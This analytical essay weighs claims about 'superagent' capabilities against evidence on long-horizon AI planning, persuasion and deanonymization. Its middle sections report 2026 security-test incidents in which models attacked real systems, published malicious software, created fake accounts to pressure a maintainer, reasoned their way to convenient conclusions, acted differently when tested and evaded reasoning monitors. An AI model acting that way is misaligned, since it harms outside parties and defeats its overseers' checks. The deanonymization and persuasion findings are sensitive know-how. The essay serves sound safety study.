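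The thought experiment leaves out an AI chief executive that is more like a superagent. It could choose a strategy that any business student would understand, but it would carry the strategy out better, by noticing a failing product in the first month, preparing for a supplier's bankruptcy, and never putting off an unpleasant decision. It wouldn't need to see further ahead than a human. So even if Barak and Edelman are right about elaborate strategies, they have answered only one of the reasons to expect an AI to be good at long-term projects.

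The human chief executive could also become a bottleneck, like the lead of a large team of agents. In practice, the chief executive would let the AI make nearly all the decisions, and the two firms would be hard to tell apart. But a human who made only the few most important decisions would still be useful if human judgment on those decisions remained better than the AI's, as Epoch's and METR's results suggest it currently is.

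In chess, which Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote, the best programs no longer seem to gain anything from a human partner. Business is much less predictable, so the same thing may happen there later or not at all, but we can't assume that a human with AI advisers will always do better than the advisers alone.

### The cognitive scores of Swedish chief executives

As evidence that intelligence matters less over long horizons, Barak and Edelman cite figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the Swedish army's entrance tests. These cover men in various elite occupations:

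| Occupation | Average cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

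Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The army reports scores on a nine-point scale, and the highest possible score is only about two standard deviations above the mean. Comparing the average for large-company chief executives with three standard deviations therefore doesn't make sense, because the test couldn't have shown an average that high even if they had one. Their average is still well below the highest possible score, so the basic observation stands.

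Among chief executives, however, average scores rise with company size, and larger companies presumably involve more people and longer plans. It is therefore hard to take the table as evidence that intelligence matters less as work becomes more strategic. The table doesn't prove that intelligence makes someone better at running a large company, since education or family background might explain both the higher scores and the jobs at larger companies.

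We would also expect a modest average if leadership required many different qualities. Suppose 12 independent traits matter equally, and cognitive ability is one of them. People who are three standard deviations above the mean on the total will, on average, be 3/√12, or about 0.87, above it on each trait. The large-company chief executives' score is almost exactly this. Cognitive ability could therefore matter as much as any other trait and still produce the numbers in the table.

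The data do support a more limited claim, that leaders need much more than the skills these tests measure. They don't show how much a leader would gain from having far more of those skills than any human has. The army's tests of its recruits also left out most of a superagent's advantages, such as being able to work all night or be in 50 meetings at once.

### Strategically superhuman agents and the moving threshold

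*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes that the threshold to watch is strategically superhuman agents, which are better strategists than the best groups of humans. This threshold is appealing because strategic ability would decide a conflict. An AI could outperform every chemist alive and still lose to a well-organised government. A strategically superhuman AI could succeed even if it were mediocre at chemistry, because it would know when to hire a chemist.

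However, the best groups of humans will be using AI as well. By the time an agent can outplan the best government or company of 2026, its opponents will have the AI of 2028 or 2030. If each new generation of AI strengthens the humans as much as the agent, the agent may never outplan them. Barak and Edelman describe this same contest.

Whether the threshold keeps moving depends on what the humans contribute. As long as they have better judgment than the AI, a mixed team can stay ahead of an agent built from the same model. If their contribution falls to zero, as seems to have happened in chess, the team is at best as good as its AI, and worse if the humans insist on approving every move.

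How much power long-term planning brings also depends on who has the newest models. Suppose a company's internal agent is six months ahead of the AI everyone else can use. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the agent's horizon stays about three times as long as that of the AI its human opponents use. The humans would have to make up the difference with better judgment, greater numbers or control of the hardware.

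The humans also need AI helpers they can trust. If an agent is misaligned and the defenders rely on copies of the same model, the copies may share its flaws or even help it. The defenders might be safer with a somewhat weaker model from another company, though models from different companies also make many of the same errors.

So there is no single point at which AI becomes strategically superhuman. The same agent might be able to defeat a city council that uses last year's chatbot but not a government that has the latest models and a large security staff. To find out whether its agent is dangerous in this way, a developer has to test it against people with the AI tools that real opponents would have, because a test against unaided people would set the threshold too low.

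### The 2022 premises in late 2026

Barak and Edelman's main prediction has held up well so far. They expected AI to be most useful for work that others can evaluate on its own merits, and thought an AI engineer would be worth more than an AI chief executive. METR and Epoch find that models do better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. But the improvement from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" in a year suggests the gap could be temporary.

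Their doubts about training have held up less well. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and similarly simple settings. It has since produced large gains in programming and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and a working week is roughly 600 times as long.

The training signal does fade exponentially as tasks get longer, but this doesn't imply a fixed limit on their length. An agent that makes a tenth as many fatal mistakes at each step can learn from tasks about ten times as long. This works only if there is a reliable signal of success at the end, and the outcome of a company's ten-year strategy still comes too late to be of much use in training.

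We have little evidence yet about the limits of prediction. AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters but haven't clearly passed them. This could mean that both have reached a ceiling, or that AI is about to overtake people. Most of the tested questions resolve within months, and it will take years to find out whether AI is better than people at predicting events five years away.

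The premise that humans would remain useful partners is now somewhat weaker. People had to step in during the first Fermat project, but the later team of 1,000 agents managed with only some milestones and earlier results as guidance.

Barak and Edelman also expected short-term AIs to be comparatively safe helpers because they wouldn't have long-term goals like taking over the world. They acknowledged that short-term AIs could cause harm in other ways, and some did in 2026, when models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Those models were working on ordinary short-term tasks and needed no plan beyond finishing the test.

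## Steady pursuit of a goal without distraction or social restraint

The models that broke into real systems in 2026 were very persistent, though they had no long-term plans. Anthropic reports that the runs behind its four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Most people would have stopped after failing to solve a puzzle for ten hours, and some would have begun to wonder whether it had a solution.

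Four of Mariven's ten properties concern will rather than intellect: directedness, alignment with the agent's own end, flow and uninhibitedness. People often notice wasted effort more easily in a colleague's work than in their own, because giving up a pet project hurts.

Flow keeps an agent working without fatigue or reluctance, while directedness and alignment determine when it stops or changes course. An agent with flow but without the other two would work tirelessly on the wrong thing. To some extent, this describes the models in the security tests. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do inside a simulated network, and attacking a stranger's software did not serve that purpose.

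### The cold email

Mariven illustrates inhibition with someone who wants to email a stranger about a possible collaboration. They worry that the email is presumptuous, spend hours on a draft, and then don't send it. Mariven thinks that five minutes of well-directed effort would produce a better result, and that another five would be enough to send slightly different versions to ten more people, who almost certainly won't compare emails.

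Emailing strangers without inhibition improves the chance of finding a collaborator. If each email has a 5% chance of leading to a collaboration, ten emails have a 40% chance of leading to at least one, and refusals do the sender almost no harm. But the emails also take up recipients' time. If 1,000 agents write to the same well-known professor and each email takes a minute to read, the professor loses almost 17 hours. Inboxes stay usable partly because people are reluctant to bother strangers.

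Mariven's other examples of easy and beneficial things that people hold back from include pirating software, lying on forms and running fake social media accounts. Unlike sending a polite email, these usually cheat somebody. Inhibition is not a very reliable guide to this difference, since many people would be more nervous about writing to a famous professor than about pirating a film. An agent without such feelings would send useful emails more often but would also have one less reason not to lie.

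### Guilt, values and rules

Suppose a false answer on a visa form would get a speaker into the country sooner. A person might refuse to give it because they would feel guilty, value honesty, fear discovery, or know that a rule forbids it. An uninhibited agent lacks only the guilt, so it could still refuse for the other reasons and could still respect other people.

Fear of discovery is the least dependable of the remaining restraints. If the lie saves $1,000 and discovery would cost $20,000, an agent that cares only about the money will lie whenever it puts the chance of discovery below 5%. Values and rules don't depend on these odds, but they work only if the agent thinks of them at the right moment and recognises that they apply. Guilt, by contrast, tends to arise involuntarily, often during the act.

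Guilt also weakens when somebody else performs the act. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they let a machine report and told it only how far to favour profit over accuracy, 12% to 16% were honest. About three quarters were honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules, probably because it is hard to write "report a one as a six" without noticing that this is cheating.

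When people gave fully dishonest instructions in ordinary language, language models carried them out far more often than human helpers did. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models tested were older, and current ones may refuse more often. The finding about people should hold for longer, and it matters for Mariven's prediction that the first superagents will be humans working with AI. In such a team, a person who could feel guilty leaves the act to an AI that feels nothing that would stop it.

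### The security tests of 2026

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model later realised its mistake and stopped immediately, but in most reruns it carried on.

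Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It worked as if in a state of flow, without ever checking whether it should be doing the task at all. It tried to get an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for one. When this failed, it found another way to register and published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it.

Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything around them was simulated, but has since concluded that their reasoning was biased towards this belief. In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, without the work that had led up to them. These copies were much more likely than the model doing the task to take the results as signs of a real system. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but did so less often when the correct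 reading would have interfered with its task.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had given the models internet access on purpose. UK AISI ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

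Mariven lists fake accounts among the things that people hold back from. Many people would find it hard to pose as a crowd to bully a stranger, even if they were sure of getting away with it. This kind of behaviour also happens outside tests. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to make them reconsider (Anthropic, 2026).

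The incidents had different technical causes. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that they shared a lack of monitoring.

### Judging an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model working on a long task periodically replaces its notes with a summary to avoid running out of room. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to replay the AISI incident in a simulator without internet access. They stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements to its summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

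After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. Only a section explicitly telling it not to attack made a large difference, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs with that section.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm real people. The size of this gap between words and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

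The models' written reasoning suggests two ways this happens. One is that the question of harm never comes up. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model may know that an action is wrong but have nothing like guilt to remind it while it works on a task.

The other is that the model finds an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that a responsible exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so this stranger must be part of the exercise. That argument already assumes the attack was part of the exercise. The model also took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although it really was 2026.

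The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because random mistakes would have pointed in both directions. They think the motive is probably to complete the assigned task. They suspect that training favours models that reach convenient conclusions, but they had no detailed information about the training. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its own training data and didn't find a definitive one, but found that adding more alignment training reduced the bias.

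### Restraint, obstacles and awareness of tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises in which they could attack an outsider. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave when it didn't complete an attack:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
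| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two models have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 seems to have restrained itself. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack was difficult. In the replay of the AISI incident, where Mythos 5 had already done much of the work, GPT-5.5 often continued the attack.

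The newer Anthropic models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also more often raise the possibility that their alignment is being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from behaving better because they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's 32% might overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated.

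Other tests give different figures for the same models. In Anthropic's replication of its own incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In OpenAI's test of difficult and impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, warned that the model noticed tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, according to the AI publication Transformer. Restraint seems to vary too much with the situation for a single percentage to describe it.

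Persistence could cause trouble in ordinary office work too, if an agent works around an obstacle without telling anyone. Suppose the agent organising the workshop can't find the budget and uses last year's figures without mentioning it. The researcher might then sign a hotel contract that she can't afford. A human assistant would probably have told her the budget was missing, if only to avoid blame.

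OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as waiting for the user's input on consequential decisions. This helps only when the model classifies a decision as consequential, and it may treat a missing file as a minor detail. A rule requiring the agent to report every missing file would not depend on this classification.

### Whether capability makes AI more single-minded

A harmful aim is more dangerous in an agent that sticks to it. In 2023, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that greater intelligence makes an agent less steady and more of a "hot mess", whose behaviour is harder to explain by any single goal. He supported this with a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and other people ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

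Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test this idea by giving a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. For example, suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers four times:

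| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

The first model is consistently wrong, as a model with the wrong goal would be, while the second is just erratic. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a probability-based version of the same split.

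The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

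Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, the models' ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to move steadily toward it. The researchers conclude that future AI failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

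This conclusion goes further than the measurements support. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes steadier. For example, an old model might have 20 units of error, 10 of them from variance, and a new model 2 units, 1.6 of them from variance. Error-incoherence would rise from 50% to 80% even though the variance had fallen.

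The measure also treats rare misbehaviour as incoherent, whatever the cause. If a harmful act is counted as 1 and its absence as 0, a model that commits the act in a share p of identical runs has a squared error of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that sabotages its users in 1% of runs scores 99%, even if it has a stable goal and limits its sabotage to avoid notice. Mythos 5, which attacked in every run with all 16 clarifications, scores 0%.

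Hägele and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of their study, which is that its tasks had clear right answers, so the training objective matched what people wanted. Where the objective doesn't match, the researchers expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. The security tests may be such a case if training rewarded models for finishing tasks by any available route. The study's models also date from 2025, long before agents could do work that takes a person a full working week.

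People who build agents work hard to reduce variance. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 80% for one answer and 29% for an average of ten. This remedy has limits in the real world because some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be averaged. But a superagent is reliable by definition, and when a system has eliminated most of its random errors, the remaining errors will tend to be consistent.

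Capability alone does not appear to determine whether a model behaves this way. In one UK AISI analysis, every model sometimes tried to cheat on security tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. UK AISI concluded that the details of training have a large influence. The attempted attacks in the 100 exercises are consistent with this. Their rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in later Anthropic models, though those models were more aware of being tested.

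### A reckless agent and an agent with its own goal

Mythos 5 looked for money to get a phone number, which it needed to get the flag. An AI seeking money for its own purposes might have taken the same steps. If the task then changed to organising a workshop, the reckless model would have no further use for money, but the other would look for ways to earn some from the workshop. Developers can therefore give an agent many unrelated tasks and look for an outcome that keeps recurring even though nobody asked for it.

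The evidence from 2026 points towards recklessness. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task. But Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer. This fits recklessness less well because it suggests that the model's answers depended partly on who would see them, though it doesn't show that the model had a secret goal.

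Developers need different remedies for reckless behaviour and for an agent with its own goal. In 22 of 25 runs, Mythos 5 obeyed an explicit order not to attack, which suggests that such orders, together with clear limits and an isolated network, should prevent most reckless behaviour. An agent with its own goal might obey the same order only until it had a better opportunity.

A reckless model can also get past some safeguards without trying to hide anything. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack because its reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks actions and their targets is harder to mislead in this way, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught these behaviours.

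The distinction matters less as tasks become longer. An agent that recklessly pursues a one-day exercise has no reason to continue after the day ends. If a company tells the same agent to maximise the company's market share over the next ten years, the agent will have a reason to gather money and overcome opposition until the ten years end or somebody changes its instructions.

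## Inferring hidden facts and testing people and systems

To overcome opposition, an agent has to know what people want and plan to do, and they may not tell it. Mariven's eighth property, deduction, would let a superagent work out such hidden facts from many small clues. The ninth, experimentation, would let it act in ways that produce more clues.

Mariven gives the example of an email that hasn't been answered after 24 hours. This is slight evidence that the recipient is reluctant, because a reluctant person is more likely to take this long than an eager one. Most of us can tell when a colleague sounds angry, but we can't review everything the colleague has said and done in the past year and compare it with what he wants. Mariven thinks a superagent could, and that its conclusions would look like magic although they required only mathematics and consistency.

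### Twenty weak clues

Suppose one of a company's 1,000 employees has leaked a document, and an investigator has no idea who. Let H be the hypothesis that a particular employee did it, and E a clue, such as a late login on the night of the leak. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the clue on the odds:

P(H | E)/P(not H | E) = [P(H)/P(not H)] × [P(E | H)/P(E | not H)]

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so here they start at 1 to 999. The last fraction is how many times more likely the clue is if the employee is guilty than if the employee is innocent. The investigator can multiply these ratios if the clues are independent, meaning that once we know whether the employee is guilty, learning one clue doesn't change the probability of the others.

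Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. If each clue is 1.5 times as likely when an employee is guilty as when they are innocent, 20 independent clues multiply the odds of guilt by 1.5^20, or about 3,300. This would raise the probability of guilt from 0.1% to 77%.

Real clues are rarely independent. Late logins, slow replies and missed lunches might all come from having a new baby. If the 20 clues provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, they multiply the odds by 7.6, and the probability of guilt stays below 1%. An investigator who treated all 20 as independent would put it at 77%. An average correlation of only 0.16 would reduce 20 clues to the equivalent of five, according to the formula for pooling forecasts.

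The investigator also has to count the clues that suggest innocence. If 12 of the 20 clues suggest guilt and eight suggest innocence equally strongly, the eight cancel out all but four of the 12, and the probability of guilt is about 0.5%. Consistency helps an agent collect and count clues, but the agent also needs a good model of what causes them.

### Whether we already have the data

Mariven claims that we very often have the data to answer our most important questions, but they are too scattered and subtle for us to process. Sociologists tested something close to this in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers submitted 160 models that used a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19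 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports results from millions of models, with thousands trained on each of hundreds of life outcomes. The models still predicted the outcomes poorly, which suggests that the earlier poor results were not just due to an unlucky choice of six outcomes.

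Whether a parent is laid off may depend on a decision the employer hasn't made yet, and no amount of processing can extract that decision from a survey. If a clue is only 1.01 times as likely when a hypothesis is true as when it is false, it takes about 815 independent clues to provide as much evidence as 20 with a ratio of 1.5. However, predicting the future is harder than inferring a fact that already exists, and a family's private messages might reveal things that its survey answers don't. Mariven's claim is most plausible for facts that have already left many separate traces, such as who wrote something.

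### Finding the author of an anonymous account

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify the users. It correctly identified 226 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

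The agent also tried to identify scientists from interviews Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. It searched for 33 scientists and proposed names for 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but couldn't fully verify them.

In a larger test, the researchers tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A model summarised each user's posts, and a search for similar summaries produced 100 candidates for each profile. A second model chose the most likely candidate, and a third checked the match. When the confidence threshold was high enough that 99% of the matches were right, this method found 45% of the people. An older method based on fixed categories such as employer and city found 0.1%.

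Another of their experiments shows that models can match more profiles when they have more clues. The researchers split each film fan's Reddit posts into two profiles by community, then had models match the profiles using only the films mentioned in each. When the two profiles shared one film, the models found 3% of the matches at 90% precision, meaning 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. When the profiles shared ten or more films, the models found 48%.

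Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues and that AI mainly makes the search cheaper. This fits Mariven's emphasis on consistency.

The Hacker News users had made no effort to hide, so people who value their anonymity would be harder to find. Every profile in these tests also had a match somewhere in the pool, which may not be true in a real search. Suppose a method correctly identifies 45% of the people in the pool and gives a wrong name for 0.5% of all accounts. If it is run on 10,000 accounts and only 100 of their owners are in the pool, it will name about 45 people correctly and 50 incorrectly.

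An agent that knows a person's name can find other facts about them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from little more than a name and an employer or university. It assembled profiles with over 90% accuracy in under ten minutes, for less than $3 each. If each fact has an independent 90% chance of being right, a profile with 20 facts has a 12% chance of containing no mistakes.

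The researchers also describe how such an agent could identify a student by combining posts that don't identify the student individually. In one post, the student shares a screenshot of a conference's acceptance email with the name hidden, and calls it a first paper. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the student's city. If the city has only one university, the conference's public list of accepted papers may reveal the name.

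### Choosing what to ask

An agent that can't find enough clues can ask questions. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which its answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty, averaged over the answers it might get. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). Let θ be the unknown fact, y the answer to question x, and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits for a certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin. Then:

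EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)] = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]

The two versions are equal, but the one on the right is often easier to use. It is the agent's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty it would still have on average if it already knew the fact. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, illustrate this with a game in which a player has to guess a famous person by asking questions:

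| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if you knew the person | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Hardly anyone knows which kind of metal Barack Obama prefers, so asking about it wouldn't help to identify him. Mariven defines the informativeness of an action as the entropy of the possible responses, H(y), which is the uncertainty about the answer. This definition doesn't subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the person's identity were known. By Mariven's measure, the question about metal is nearly as good as the question about Europe. A superagent that followed it would waste time on questions with random answers.

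Language models haven't been very good at choosing questions. Choudhury and colleagues had models list possible answers, estimate the information gain of several questions and ask the one with the highest estimate. This raised their success rate in a guessing game by an average of 37 percentage points compared with just telling them to play.

Models can also learn the skill in training. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, used a puzzle in which a player must work out three hidden logic circuits. The best general model in the results they cite scored about 40%. A small model that they trained to imitate a program that maximised information gain scored 97%, but it couldn't apply the skill to a new kind of task. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the skill did transfer, perhaps because the training started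 with a model that reasons before it answers.

They also note that always asking the most informative next question can be short-sighted. For example, a list of who had access to the leaked document might not incriminate anyone, but the investigator would learn from it whom to question next.

### Messages that inform the sender and influence the reader

A message can also change the person who receives it. Suppose the workshop organiser thinks there is a 20% chance that a speaker is wavering. It writes that it is about to buy her a nonrefundable ticket and asks whether Thursday still suits her. If a committed speaker would reply within a day 90% of the time and a wavering one 30% of the time, a reply within a day lowers the chance that she is wavering to 8%, while no reply raises it to 64%. On average, the test removes 0.21 of the organiser's initial 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The message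 also makes her less likely to cancel, since most people find it harder to back out after confirming.

These two purposes can conflict. If the message were so insistent that even wavering speakers replied at once, the organiser would learn nothing from a quick reply. An agent that wants to know what people really think therefore has to push them less.

Mariven expects a superagent's influence to be subtle. It might make a slightly wrong claim about a subject that the reader cares about. The reader would feel compelled to correct it, and would reveal what he knows without sensing that anyone was drawing him out.

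### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct kind of influence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000, except for the ordinary participants among them, whose bonus was £10.

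| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 4.1 |

The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

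The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

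*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of what makes AI persuasive, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Giving the models information about each participant increased their persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average, while training with ten times as much computation increased it by about 1.6 points. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies tested.

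The researchers also ran a large-scale version of Mariven's experimentation. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. One small open model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model.

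Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. When the 2026 researchers contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

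### Eight weeks of hints

In these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation about a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

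Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features that encouraged discussion of the economy. But this doesn't fully explain the small effect, since the estimate was only 0.068 even for people who did receive an argument. A passing remark probably persuades much less than a long, detailed conversation. Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

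So far, the evidence supports a blunter kind of influence than Mariven describes. However, the chatbot in this experiment was deliberately restrained and didn't adjust its approach to each user's reactions, whereas a superagent would. Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them also reduces its effect, which is a weakness of open persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found this in a British experiment with 1,500 participants.

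Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation, since a cleverer person still struggles to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. The contest with the debaters is evidence against this, because even world champions had not reached the limit of persuasion by text. But the AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed, so the lead isn't good evidence that greater intelligence makes a better manipulator. Giving up an opinion about a policy is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a bone. The donations came closer to a real sacrifice, though nobody could lose more than £1. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could get people to do something they strongly opposed.

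An agent that can hold many conversations may not need to be very persuasive. If it needs one accomplice and asks 1,000 people, each with a 0.5% chance of agreeing, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one. But if each person also has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is the same 99% chance that at least one of them will.

### Recognising a test

Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect secret persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. This works only if the chatbot treats the auditors like everyone else. A model can use the details of a conversation to work out whether it is being tested, just as it can use the details of a post to work out who wrote it.

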